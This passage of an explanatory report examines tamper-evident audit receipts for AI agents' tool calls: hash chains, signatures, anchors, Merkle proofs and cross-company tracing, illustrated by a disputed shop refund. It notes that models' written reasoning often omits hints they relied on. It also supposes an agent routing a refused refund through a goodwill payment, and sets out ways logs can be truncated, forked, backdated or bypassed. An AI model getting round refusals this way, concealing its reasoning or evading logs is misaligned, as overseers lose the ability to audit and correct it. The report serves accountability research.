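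To prevent guessing, the shop can add a salt, which is a long random value, to the data before computing the digest, and keep the salt apart from the receipt. Someone without the salt can't test guesses against the digest. If the shop gives an investigator the salt and the original text, the investigator can confirm that the two produce the digest in the receipt, but nobody can make this check if the shop loses the salt.

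For the refund, a sensible receipt would keep the amount, currency and order number readable, because the shop's rules depend on them. It would contain salted digests of the customer's message and the note, with the full text in a separate store that few people can open. The store must keep the text for as long as someone may need to question the refund. If it deleted transcripts after 30 days, as Claude Code does by default, it would no longer have the text to check against the digests.

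### Should the receipt include the model's reasoning?

Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer or act. The most disputed question about a receipt's contents is whether to keep this reasoning.

The case for keeping the agent's reasoning is that the other fields show what the agent did and what it had read, but not why it acted. Guidance from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 advises developers to log reasoning traces, including how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. Yu argues in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) that an audit trail should record why an agent decided to act as well as what happened. In the shop's case, only the reasoning could show whether the model treated the goodwill payment as a way around the refusal or as an ordinary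 next step.

The objection is that the reasoning may not describe what produced the action. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that people increasingly use chains of thought as audit logs, and warns that these audits are unsound if the text does not reflect the model's computation. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 work in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. The note about 400 dollars resembles a hint, so the model could have taken the amount from it without saying so.

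Other results are less uniform. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that models trained to reason are more faithful than those without such training, though far from perfect. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review, describes evidence that written reasoning influences the answer more when a problem demands more computation. Routine refunds are easy, so the reasoning recorded for them may have less influence on the decision. The review concludes that faithfulness is a highly unstable signal, and adds that training rewards models for giving reasons that people find acceptable, which may not be the reasons that determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness also depends on how a cue reaches the model.

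Researchers also disagree about the test. Some argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so a figure such as 20 percent may understate how much an auditor can learn. The shop can decide to keep the text without first settling how far to trust the reasoning.

A reasonable compromise is to store the reasoning with the transcript, under the same restrictions, and put a salted digest of it in the receipt. Sharif's draft has an optional field for an unsalted digest of the reasoning. The digest would show that nobody had rewritten the text after the dispute began, but not that the text was a true account. An auditor should give more weight to an admission in the reasoning than to the absence of one. If the model wrote that the refund had failed and that a goodwill payment might get through, the accountant would have a strong lead to check against the refusal and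 the second call. But the model might have issued the second call for that reason without writing it down.

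## What can a signed and chained log prove, and what can it not?

A signed and chained log lets an auditor detect whether someone without the signing key has changed, removed or reordered earlier records. It can't show that the records are true, that they cover every action, or that the holder of the key has not rewritten them.

The techniques are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces linked digests to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping. Schneier and Kelsey later used related methods to protect logs on machines that an intruder might take over.

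### How the chain works

In Sahu's format, the enforcement point carries out the first four of these steps for each receipt, and an auditor's program carries out the last.

1. Arrange the receipt's fields as an agreed sequence of bytes, in a fixed order and without spaces. This is the canonical byte sequence.
2. Include among those fields the digest of the previous line in the log. The first receipt has no such digest.
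3. Sign the bytes with the secret key.
4. Append the receipt to the log as a new line, together with the signature and the public key.
5. Go through the lines in order. For each one, rebuild the byte sequence, check the signature, compute the digest of the line before and compare it with the digest in the receipt. Check also that the public key is the shop's.

The auditor needs to get the shop's public key from somewhere other than the log, because anyone can create a pair of keys, sign a false receipt and enclose the matching public key. Another Internet-Draft, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), warns that a signature checked only against an enclosed key is worse than no signature, because it gives false assurance.

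Suppose the shop's log contains receipts for the refusal of the refund, the supervisor's approval of the goodwill payment, and the payment itself. The approval receipt contains H(refusal), the digest of the refusal's line, and the payment receipt contains H(approval), the digest of the approval's line. The table shows what an auditor would find if someone without the key tampered with the approval.

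| Change | Signatures | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the approver's name | The approval's signature fails | The edited line no longer matches H(approval) in the payment receipt |
| Delete the approval | All valid | The payment receipt contains H(approval), but the line before it is now the refusal |
| Move the approval after the payment | All valid | The payment and approval receipts both contain the digest of a line that no longer comes before them |

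Signatures without links would reveal an edited receipt but not a deleted one. If the receipts were linked but not signed, anyone could delete the approval and hide the gap by replacing H(approval) in the payment receipt with H(refusal). In a log with both, the signature covers that digest, so replacing it would invalidate the payment receipt's signature.

Sahu's draft includes a test case in which the digest of the first line begins 18a2a79a and the second receipt contains that digest. If someone changes the user's name in the first line from "alice" to "mallory", a correct program reports a failed signature at line 1 and a broken link at line 2.

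A small gap remains for fields that companies add to a receipt, because the signature does not cover them. The link in the next receipt protects these fields, since its digest covers the whole earlier line, but the last line in the log has no later receipt. Until another receipt follows the payment receipt, someone could change its added fields without detection.

### Why two programs can disagree about the bytes

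Digests and signatures depend on exact bytes, not on meaning, so writing the same data differently changes the digest completely. Most of these formats use JSON, a text format that allows the same data to be written in many ways. One program might write an amount before its currency, and another after it. Programs also differ in how they write fractions and sort field names that contain unusual characters.

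An auditor's program that rebuilds the bytes differently from the signer will report tampering where there was none. Sahu advises companies to avoid fractions by recording money in its smallest unit, for example by writing a payment as 40,000 cents. A lenient program may make the opposite error and accept two different receipts as the same.

Mistakes about which bytes a signature covers are easy to make. Farley's draft allows two layouts for a receipt, and the signature covers different bytes in each, so a program that applies the wrong rule rejects correctly signed receipts. Farley says a reviewer who built an independent checking program found that sections of the previous version contradicted each other about what the signature covered. An earlier version described signing a digest of the bytes in one place and the bytes themselves in another.

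Sahu avoids the problem for the links by computing each digest from the previous line exactly as the signer transmitted it, including its signature. The auditor's program can then hash the bytes it received without rebuilding anything. But the shop has to keep the original file. If it loads the log into a database and exports it with different spacing, every link breaks even though the content is the same. The signatures still depend on the canonical byte sequence, so programs can still disagree about whether a signature is valid.

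Each of Farley's links is a digest of a standardised version of the previous receipt, including its signature. *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026) leaves the signature out. According to Farley, if the digest doesn't cover the signature, someone with a new key can re-sign an old receipt without breaking the chain.

### What the chain cannot detect

An action that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. If the shop's harness had a second route to the tool server that bypassed the enforcement point, a 400-dollar payment could go out without a receipt. The next receipt would link to the refusal, and every check would pass. Numbering the receipts wouldn't help, because the signer would number only those it wrote. Sahu therefore says that a valid log supports the claim that nobody has altered it since it was written, but not that it shows everything the agent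 did.

A crash, like a bypass, can leave an action without a record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) follows the record of a policy decision from the moment the system confirms it to its recovery after a failure. If the system confirms the record before saving it to permanent storage and then crashes, the shop could pay the money and lose the receipt.

Someone can also delete the last records without breaking the chain. If the approval and the payment were deleted from the shop's log, the refusal would remain, with a valid signature. It would then look as if the shop had blocked the 400 dollars and nothing more had happened. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of such a log. The checking program caught edits and forged signatures, but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. Farley considers this the most important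 omission to guard against, since an operator with something to hide will usually want to hide the latest receipt.

The absence of a refusal record does not prove that the system never consulted its policy, because the refusal may have been the last record and someone may have removed it. Dembowski's draft is too optimistic in stating that the absence does prove this.

Anyone who holds the key can write a false history. The shop could discard the refusal, then write and sign new receipts for the approval and the payment. The resulting log would contain two receipts and show no sign of the change. An intruder who stole the key could do the same.

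Records written before an intruder takes over the logging machine can be partly protected. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine keeps replacing its secret key and erasing the old one, so an intruder who takes over on Friday can't forge Thursday's entries. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, call this goal forward integrity and note that outsiders don't know when a logger became dishonest. If the shop that keeps the log is dishonest from the start, there are no earlier honest entries to protect.

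The times in a log are also the signer's claim. If the supervisor approved the payment only the next morning, after the money had gone, the shop could write all three receipts that morning and backdate them to the previous afternoon. The signatures would still be valid and the receipts would be in the correct order.

Finally, two writers can fork a chain, splitting it into two branches. Suppose the shop runs two copies of its enforcement point to handle busy periods, and both read the refusal as the latest line. Each then writes a receipt containing H(refusal). The receipt that comes second in the file will fail its link check, even though nobody has tampered with the log. Sahu gives each writer its own log and has the auditor merge them. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead send all records through a single writer and mark those that belong to simultaneous calls.

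A fork can also be deliberate. The shop could keep one valid log that includes the refusal and another that doesn't, and show each to a different auditor. Neither auditor would notice unless they compared copies.

### Signers and anchors outside the shop

If the signer is separate from the agent, the agent can't forge receipts, but an operator that runs both still can. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a proxy that compares each tool call with a signed statement of what the agent may do, then records every permission and refusal in a chained log. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log in the operator's own trust domain "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model". Dembowski suggests that a signing service in a different trust domain also sign each receipt. The operator could then rewrite its history only with the help of whoever held the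 other key.

An anchor is a statement of a log's length and latest digest, held by someone other than the log's keeper. Sahu's minimum anchor is a signed statement of the chain's identity, the number of records and the latest digest. If the shop sent its outside accountant such a statement every evening, the accountant would have a record count of 3 and a latest digest of H(payment). If the approval and payment later disappeared, the log would have one record instead of three. If the shop rewrote all three records, the latest digest would differ from the accountant's copy.

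Where the anchor is kept matters more than what it contains. Farley points out that anyone who can delete the receipts can also delete an anchor stored beside them. Dembowski's checkpoints include a record count and a digest but are stored in the same file as the receipts, and the draft recommends publishing a digest of each checkpoint elsewhere. Even a well-placed anchor covers only the records that came before it, so a payment made at five o'clock has no protection until that evening's anchor is created.

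An outside timestamp limits how far the shop can backdate a log. Under RFC 3161, an internet specification from 2001, a timestamping authority issues a signed token that ties a digest of the log to a time. The token proves that the log existed by that time. If the shop obtained a token every hour, it could not write the afternoon's receipts the next morning and have a token from the afternoon that matched them. The token would show that the record of the supervisor pressing the button existed by a certain hour, but not when the supervisor pressed it.

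### Proving one record among a million

To check that a simple chain leads from one receipt to an anchored digest, an auditor also needs every later receipt. The shop would therefore have to disclose other customers' refunds to settle a dispute about one lamp.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software computes a digest of each record, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until a single digest remains, called the root. With four records whose digests are d₁ to d₄, and with ‖ meaning "joined to", the root is

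root = H( H(d₁ ‖ d₂) ‖ H(d₃ ‖ d₄) )

Suppose the payment is the third record. The shop can prove that the payment is in the log by giving the auditor the payment receipt, d₄, and H(d₁ ‖ d₂). The auditor computes d₃ from the receipt, combines it with the other two values, and compares the result with the anchored root. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other records, as long as nobody can guess them from their digests.

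Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, about 20 digests prove one record's place among a million. At 32 bytes each, they total about 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), which applies Merkle trees to agents' actions, cites Crosby and Wallach's result that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes 3 kilobytes.

Crosby and Wallach also require the logger to prove that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. An auditor who kept last month's root can then check that the logger has only added entries since. In their 2009 tests, the software handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second. They stress that auditing matters as much as the data structure, because a dishonest logger runs little risk if nobody asks for the proofs.

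Two programs can build different trees from the same records, just as they can encode the same record as different bytes. With five records, Farley's rule groups the first four and joins the fifth at the top, so the proof for the fifth record needs one digest. If a program pads the tree to eight places, that proof needs three. Bindschaedler and colleagues fill the empty places by repeating the last record's digest, which gives a different root from Farley's rule for the same five records.

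### Transparency services

A transparency service keeps a log on behalf of others. RFC 9943, which the IETF published in June 2026, describes an architecture in which companies register signed statements with such a service and get back a proof of registration. The RFC confusingly calls this proof a receipt.

The model has worked on a large scale in Certificate Transparency, whose public logs, built on Merkle trees, record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* reports that these logs now cover billions of certificates. Farley describes a working proof of concept that submits agents' receipts to Rekor, a public log run by the Sigstore project. With Rekor's proof, anyone can check that a receipt existed at a certain time without trusting the company that wrote it.

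The shop could replace the evening message to the accountant with a transparency service, whose record the customer's bank could check too. The service could show different histories to different people, so outsiders would still have to compare what they received. Sahu doesn't require a service, because some companies run agents on networks with no outside connection.

### Public ledgers: the Agent Flight Recorder

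Bindschaedler and colleagues built the Agent Flight Recorder to anchor agents' logs in a public ledger, a blockchain that anyone can read and no single company controls.

The recorder writes each tool call as a structured event and links it to the previous one. After every 100 events, it closes the batch and computes a Merkle root for it. It then combines this root, Mₜ, with the result for the previous batch:

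Rₜ = H( Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁ )

For each batch, the ledger stores only the 32-byte Rₜ and a pointer to the previous batch. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch's pointer no longer matches the batch before it. The company keeps the events themselves and can encrypt each one with a separate key, so it can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the other 997.

The researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The chain alone detected edits and deletions at every position except the last. It detected every reordering but none of the forks, because each branch of a fork was valid. The full system detected all the tampering. This result depends on the original batch digests surviving, and the researchers acknowledge that detecting a log cut short after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

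Larger batches cost less but leave recent events without an anchor for longer. The table gives the cost of anchoring 100,000 events, at one per second, on Ethereum and on a layer-2 network, which is cheaper and settles its transactions on Ethereum.

| Events in a batch | Time covered by a batch | Ethereum | Layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
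| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The researchers measured the work per transaction on a test network but assumed the prices, which fluctuate. The median time to record an event was about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the ledger's advantage is that the parties to a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. They did not build the alternatives to compare them, and they accept that a company needs only a chain and write-once storage for internal audits. If the parties have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. The shop and its payment company already have a contract in which they could name an auditor, so they have little need for a ledger.

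A ledger also can't restore lost evidence. If the shop deletes its receipts, the 32 bytes prove that a log existed but reveal nothing about its contents. The shop could also delay its anchors, and only someone watching for them would notice.

### What Aegis measured

Signing and chaining add little to the time an agent takes. *Governed MCP* (2026) measured 0.73 microseconds to add one record to a chain of digests. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds, or about 0.02 percent of a one-second model call. Most of that time was spent verifying signatures.

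The times reported for Aegis, the enforcement point that Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) present in *AEGIS*, cover more of the work, including extracting the text of the call, sending it to the checking service, classifying it and applying the rules. The same process produces signed and chained records. The 8.3-millisecond median for Aegis that Nian and colleagues report comes from 1,000 consecutive calls, of which 1 percent took more than 23.1 milliseconds.

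Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set before they had any effect. It also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent). At that rate, an agent making 1,000 similar calls a day would trigger about 12 false alarms.

A curated test set shows that a system recognises the kinds of attack the test's makers thought of. The 48 attacks in this set covered seven categories, including data theft and unauthorised tool use. Even a perfect score on 48 randomly sampled real attacks would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent, and these were not randomly sampled. An attacker can also look for methods that the set leaves out. The harmless calls in the test were database queries, file reads, requests to other services and text processing, so the false-alarm rate for refunds could be quite different.

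These figures show that a company can check and record every call without noticeably slowing its agent, which answers the complaint that such records add too much overhead. None of them measures how well the log resists tampering.

### Are missing records the bigger problem?

A sceptic could argue that most disputes arise from missing records rather than altered ones, so the cryptography addresses the wrong problem. The shop's case fits this view, since nobody altered anything and the approval screen left out the refusal. Some default settings also leave records missing, because they omit tool arguments or delete transcripts after a month. Nian and colleagues call missing logs a structural feature of real deployments, because people copy agents' output into emails and reports without the data behind it, and each company may hold only part of the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues state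 that completeness is not one of their goals.

A record may be missing because somebody deleted it. In an ordinary database, a deleted refusal looks the same as one that never happened, but deleting it from an anchored chain leaves a broken link or a wrong count. If the chain is anchored frequently, a dishonest shop has to leave a refusal out when it happens, before it knows which payment a customer will dispute, or leave out refusals routinely. An auditor could discover routine omissions by sending a test request that the rules should block.

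Alteration is a practical risk, since transcripts from the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face contained falsified entries. A company has to start signing before a dispute arises because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a late signature protects a record from then on but can't show that nobody changed it earlier.

Special hardware could make it harder to bypass the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the enforcement point on a chip that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An auditor could then check that the shop had used a published version of the program that records every call it receives. They have not built this, and it would still miss a payment that didn't go through the enforcement point.

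The sceptic is right that a shop should record refusals, amounts and what its supervisors saw before it pays for anchors. Signing and chaining those records then costs very little, and sending the latest hash to the accountant each evening is enough to expose most later deletions.

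## How can one action be traced across several agents and organisations?

An investigator can trace an action from one company to the next only if something in the first company's record also appears in the second's. Signatures and hash chains protect each log separately, but they don't link the logs to each other.

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp asks the shop for a replacement instead of a refund and gives her new address. The shop's agent passes the job to a delivery company's agent with the message "Send a replacement for order 1182 to the customer," which leaves out the new address. The delivery agent finds the old address in its record of the first delivery and calls a warehouse company's dispatch tool, and the warehouse sends the lamp to her old flat.

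| Party | What its records contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Her message with the new address | Everything after the shop's reply |
| Shop | Her message, the request to the delivery agent, the reply that a replacement was on its way | The address on the parcel and the warehouse's part in the job |
| Delivery company | The shop's request, the address lookup, the call to the dispatch tool | The customer's message |
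| Warehouse | An order from the delivery company's account, with her name and old address | The shop, both agents and what the customer asked for |

All these records are accurate, and every call succeeded. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the customer's message with the shop's request. But an investigator who starts from the parcel reaches the warehouse first, and the warehouse's records lead only to the delivery company.

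*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how an agent can shorten, change or drop part of a task at each handover. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28 percent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. The figure is only indicative, because industry surveys can reflect commercial interests and who chose to respond.

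### Where the link breaks

If the delivery company uses one account at the warehouse for all its agents, staff and scripts, the warehouse can show which company placed the order, but not which agent placed it or for which shop. An API key, a secret string that a program sends with each call, has the same weakness because the warehouse accepts it from anyone who holds it. Even a well-managed account may not identify the person behind a request. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, every call in Amazon Bedrock Agents can be traced to the agent's verified role, but that role does not identify the person the agent is working for.

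Separate accounts for each agent would help, but the connection between an action and whoever started it can also be lost at the token, the credential that a program presents to a service. If the delivery agent's token names only the delivery agent, the warehouse receives a valid request from a known caller and has no reason to check who was behind it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes such calls as more dangerous than unauthenticated ones because they look legitimate. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules do not solve this problem, because they cover one connection between a client and a server and do not pass on information about the earlier steps.

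An identifier can also disappear along the way. The shop might number its request, but the delivery company's software might drop the number because the dispatch tool has no field for it. The investigator would then have to match the records by their content and time.

Matching log entries by time is unreliable when the companies' clocks disagree. Suppose the warehouse receives ten calls a minute from the delivery company's account, and the two clocks may differ by up to two minutes. A call the delivery company logged at 14:00 could then match any of about 40 calls in the warehouse's log. The customer's name would identify the dispatch order, but not the stock check the agent made just before it.

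### What can carry the link

W3C Trace Context, a web standard for following requests between systems, puts two identifiers in the header of each request. One stays the same for the whole job, and the other identifies the step that made the call. If all three companies stored both, an investigator could search their logs for the shared identifier and put the steps in order without relying on clocks. But the identifiers contain no names or permissions, and a caller can send false identifiers. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) says the standard would need extending to cover identity, delegation and authorisation.

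OAuth, a common framework for giving programs limited access to other services, can carry the names. Under its token exchange standard, RFC 8693, a program can swap the token it received for one that works at the next service. The new token can include an actor claim, which names whoever is acting on another party's behalf, and one actor claim can contain an earlier one. The delivery agent's token for the warehouse could include:

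`{"sub": "customer-771", "act": {"sub": "delivery-agent", "act": {"sub": "shop-agent"}}}`

Here the customer is the person represented, the delivery agent is the current caller and the shop's agent is the previous one. If the warehouse stored these fields, its own log would contain the whole chain. Under RFC 8693, earlier actors are informational only, so the warehouse should not use them to decide whether to allow the call.

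This works only if the companies accept tokens based on each other's tokens and every step uses OAuth. In a mailing-list reply to a proposal for IETF work on auditing, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses cookies, API keys or a company's own session tokens.

A chain of names also doesn't show what anyone asked for. The token above would be equally valid for a dispatch to either address. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* traces several weaknesses in the systems it examines to this omission, because their components pass each other a credential without the task.

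Signed delegation records can include the terms of the task. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues propose a delegation token that links a user's identity to an agent's. They argue that software should translate permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can review. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol, a related design, records the person's authorisation at the start of a session, and each agent adds a signed entry as it passes the work on. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can check the chain offline. If the signed terms had included the new address, the warehouse could have refused the order.

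*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) describes a protocol in which the user signs a record that goes into an append-only log before the agent starts. The record contains the limits of the task, a time window, a digest of the operator's instructions and a commitment to the state of the model. The aim is to rely less on the operator's word. But a customer in a support chat is unlikely to have a signing key, and if the shop signed for her, the record would again depend on the shop.

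Even a signature from the customer would prove only that her key authorised the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes this from proof that a person intended a particular result. No signature can prove that intent, because a model's reasoning comes between the task she approved and the call to the warehouse. Signed chains also require every agent involved to add its entry, and the evidence for them so far comes from designs and prototypes within single organisations.

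Identifiers for the agents themselves would help the warehouse see what kind of caller it is dealing with. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses identifiers that show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly want an agent's credentials to distinguish it from a program that a person operates. The warehouse would still have to decide whose claims to trust about an agent from a company it had never dealt with.

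Receipts can also refer to one another. The warehouse's receipt could contain the digest of the delivery company's receipt, which could contain the digest of the shop's. A receipt can only refer to earlier ones, so the shop would learn about the dispatch only if the other companies sent their receipts back.

Sahu's format lets companies add identifiers for matching records across systems as unsigned extra fields, but putting them in the signed params field would be safer. The signature also covers the names of the agent and the user, but Sahu warns that the names are only the signer's claim unless an outside identity system confirms them.

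### An architecture for joining the records

Kühlewind and Birkholz combine several of these mechanisms in an Internet-Draft, last updated on 7 September 2026. Each participant records its own behaviour, and every record includes a shared audit context with an identifier for the whole job, a reference to an earlier event, the current actor and the party it is acting for. The auditor later uses these identifiers to join the records, so no central system has to observe everything as it happens.

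The draft proposes four types of record.

| Record | What it captures | In the lamp case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents | The customer's message with her new address |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The shop's agent lets the delivery agent send one lamp by tomorrow |
| Action | An operation at the point where it took effect | The dispatch, as the warehouse received it |
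| Authorisation transition | A change in permissions and what caused it | The customer approves a replacement |

The last type matters because permissions can change during a job. If the customer cancelled at 15:00 and the warehouse dispatched the lamp at 15:05, the sequence of transitions would show that the permission had already ended.

The draft's sample action record describes an agent creating a calendar event. It includes the time, the agent, the user, the service, the operation, the delegation chain and the permission with its expiry, but not the arguments of the call. A similar record would show that the delivery agent had permission to dispatch a lamp, but not where the lamp went. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the examples as illustrative and the field names as placeholders, so a later format could add the arguments or a digest of them.

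The draft leaves the exact formats to later specifications. It also has two versions of the delegation chain, a cryptographically protected one in the token and a simple list of names for headers and records, and nobody has yet specified how to reconcile them. Sahu suggests that the receipt format could be one concrete form of record within the architecture.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture can't help if a dishonest service refuses to record what happened on its side, or if all the operators collude. If the warehouse kept no record of the dispatch, the only account might be the delivery company's account of its own call.

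The architecture does not yet have a working group. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested an IETF session to form one, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July.

### Matching records without exposing them

Existing methods work much better inside one organisation than between several. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* rated three arrangements against seven requirements, including a tamper-resistant log that connects actions to people. For the log, an MCP server inside one company received "partial" and Amazon Bedrock Agents "substantial". A workflow between two companies received "none", as it did on the other six requirements.

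The low rating partly follows from how the researchers set up the case. They found no documented system of this kind in the literature they reviewed, so they invented one in which the companies shared no identity provider, policy vocabulary or log store. The rating is therefore weak evidence about any particular pair of companies, but the lack of a documented example suggests that few people have published a solution.

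The shop and the warehouse may still define "replacement" differently in their permissions, and companies have no agreed rule on whose evidence should decide a dispute over liability or how much of the chain each should keep. A shared vocabulary such as the W3C's PROV-DM standard solves only part of this. It can describe the delivery agent as acting on behalf of the shop's agent, and the shop's agent as acting on behalf of the customer, but it doesn't protect the records or match them across companies.

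Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the shared identifier that makes tracing possible also lets services connect a user's activities, and that the audit context can show who took part earlier and roughly how large the job was. The warehouse could learn which shops the delivery company works for and how much business each one brings.

One remedy is to encrypt the identifiers so that only chosen auditors can read them. Another is for the company to replace the chain with a meaningless code before passing it on, and to keep the only record of what the code stands for. This would hide the shop from the warehouse, but an investigator could trace the parcel back to the customer only if the shop still had that record and agreed to share it.

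The records may contain medical, legal or financial details about people who never used the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could prove that a delegation chain followed a policy without revealing the chain. Such proofs are well studied for individual credentials, but delegation chains involve several issuers and permissions written in ordinary language. It is not clear what can be proved about these chains or how much computation the proofs would require.

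### Who should keep the merged record?

Companies can send their records to a neutral custodian as events happen, or keep separate logs and join them when a dispute arises. According to Sahu, an Internet-Draft by Emirdag provides for an independent custodian of the log. Work between organisations usually has no such custodian, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, though methods for tracing authority and auditing actions often assume one.

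The case for a custodian is strongest when the companies have opposing interests. The delivery company could not quietly change a record after the customer complained, or delete it under a shorter retention policy. The custodian could also use a single clock to record when each record arrived, and its copy would survive if one of the companies closed. But it could hold only what the companies sent, and having several companies' records in one place would attract thieves. The companies would also have to agree on whom to trust and who should pay.

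With separate logs, each company keeps control of its customers' data and discloses only the records that matter to a dispute. The companies already have most of these logs, and most jobs never lead to a dispute. However, someone first has to realise that two logs describe the same event, as OpenAI and Hugging Face had to do after the July 2026 intrusion. By then, one company may have deleted its records or may refuse to share them. The companies also cannot add an identifier later if none was passed on at the time.

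Kühlewind and Birkholz also describe a middle option, in which each agent has its own store and sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. The shop and the delivery company would then have copies of each other's records, so each could notice if the other changed its own. This requires more trust in the operators than an independent store does, and the shop would see the warehouse's records only if the delivery company forwarded them.

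For a misdirected lamp, separate logs are enough if the companies' contracts require them to store a shared identifier, keep their records for the same period and disclose them in a dispute. A custodian is easier to justify for large payments or medical data, where a company may have strong reasons to withhold its records. The custodian could hold only digests of the records to protect confidentiality, but then it could not replace a deleted record, and the time of each entry would still reveal that something had happened.

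## Why is there no standard format?

Companies have no shared format for recording agents' actions, mainly because nobody has yet made them exchange such records and because the people designing formats disagree about what one record should cover. By September 2026, at least twelve Internet-Drafts had proposed formats for these records, but no IETF working group had adopted any of them.

### Who is working on one?

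Sahu lists seven rival drafts, including Sharif's and Farley's. Three of the seven build on the transparency services of RFC 9943, which came from the SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) working group. They are *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) and a draft by Steven Mih. Sahu's list omits Dembowski's draft and three others: *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) and *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026).

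No IETF working group has adopted any of the twelve drafts. An adopted draft has a file name that starts with "draft-ietf", and none of these do. Some look more official, such as Sharif's, which has the subtitle "A Standard Logging Format for Autonomous AI Systems" and is marked for the IETF's standards track, but Sharif chose both the subtitle and the marking. Most of the drafts are still current. Sharif, Farley, Sahu and Toraman published versions in August 2026 that expire in February or March 2027. Emirdag's and Dembowski's drafts expire in October 2026 unless renewed.

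The IETF has no obvious group to standardise a format for agents' records. Kühlewind requested a session to form a working group on auditing, called AUDIT, and listed a data model for records as the only entirely new thing the group would need to create. The request was unsuccessful. SCITT's charter excludes formats for the contents of the statements that companies register. In slides from SCITT's meeting on 24 July, Mih proposed leaving agents' records to AUDIT "when it charters" (IETF, 2026).

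ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, also addresses part of the problem. It had reached its final draft when Sahu cited it in August. According to Sahu, it describes what information a log should hold but doesn't prescribe a format that different companies' programs could read and check for tampering. The standard isn't yet well known, even among people writing audit formats. Sharif's draft claims to support it but describes it as a standard for the life cycle of AI systems, and Sahu found no published work that matched a receipt's fields to it.

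OpenTelemetry's names for agents' steps are still in development. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, which AWS, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022, gives security products common field names for events such as logins and file changes. It standardises how events are described but leaves each company to protect the records. In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project in early 2026 on identity and authorisation for AI agents, including auditing. The centre's projects show companies how to combine existing products and standards, so this one is unlikely to produce a new record format.

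### Five drafts compared

| Draft | Author's affiliation | What one record covers | Required fields | Link to the previous record | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | CyberSecAI Ltd | An event, such as a tool call, a decision or an error | 12 | Required; digest of the standardised record, with any signature | Optional, ECDSA |
| Farley | ScopeBlind | A decision to allow, refuse or hold a tool call | 8, including 3 in the signature | Optional; digest of the standardised receipt, with its signature | Required, usually Ed25519 |
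| Sahu | kriya native | An action that an agent attempted | 7, plus the link after the first receipt | Required; digest of the exact bytes sent | Required, Ed25519 |
| Dembowski | None given | A tool call, a model call, a decision or a handover | 9 | Required; digest of the standardised receipt, without its signature | Required, Ed25519 |
| xkumakichi | None given (a pseudonym) | One attempt to run a tool | 10 | None | Required from the agent, recommended from the caller; Ed25519 |

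ECDSA and Ed25519 are two methods of signing, and a program that knows only one can't check signatures made with the other.

All five drafts use JSON and the SHA-256 hash function, and none needs an outside service to check a record. Emirdag's design does need one, because an independent custodian has to keep the log. Sahu takes the similarity of so many unrelated designs as evidence that the need is real.

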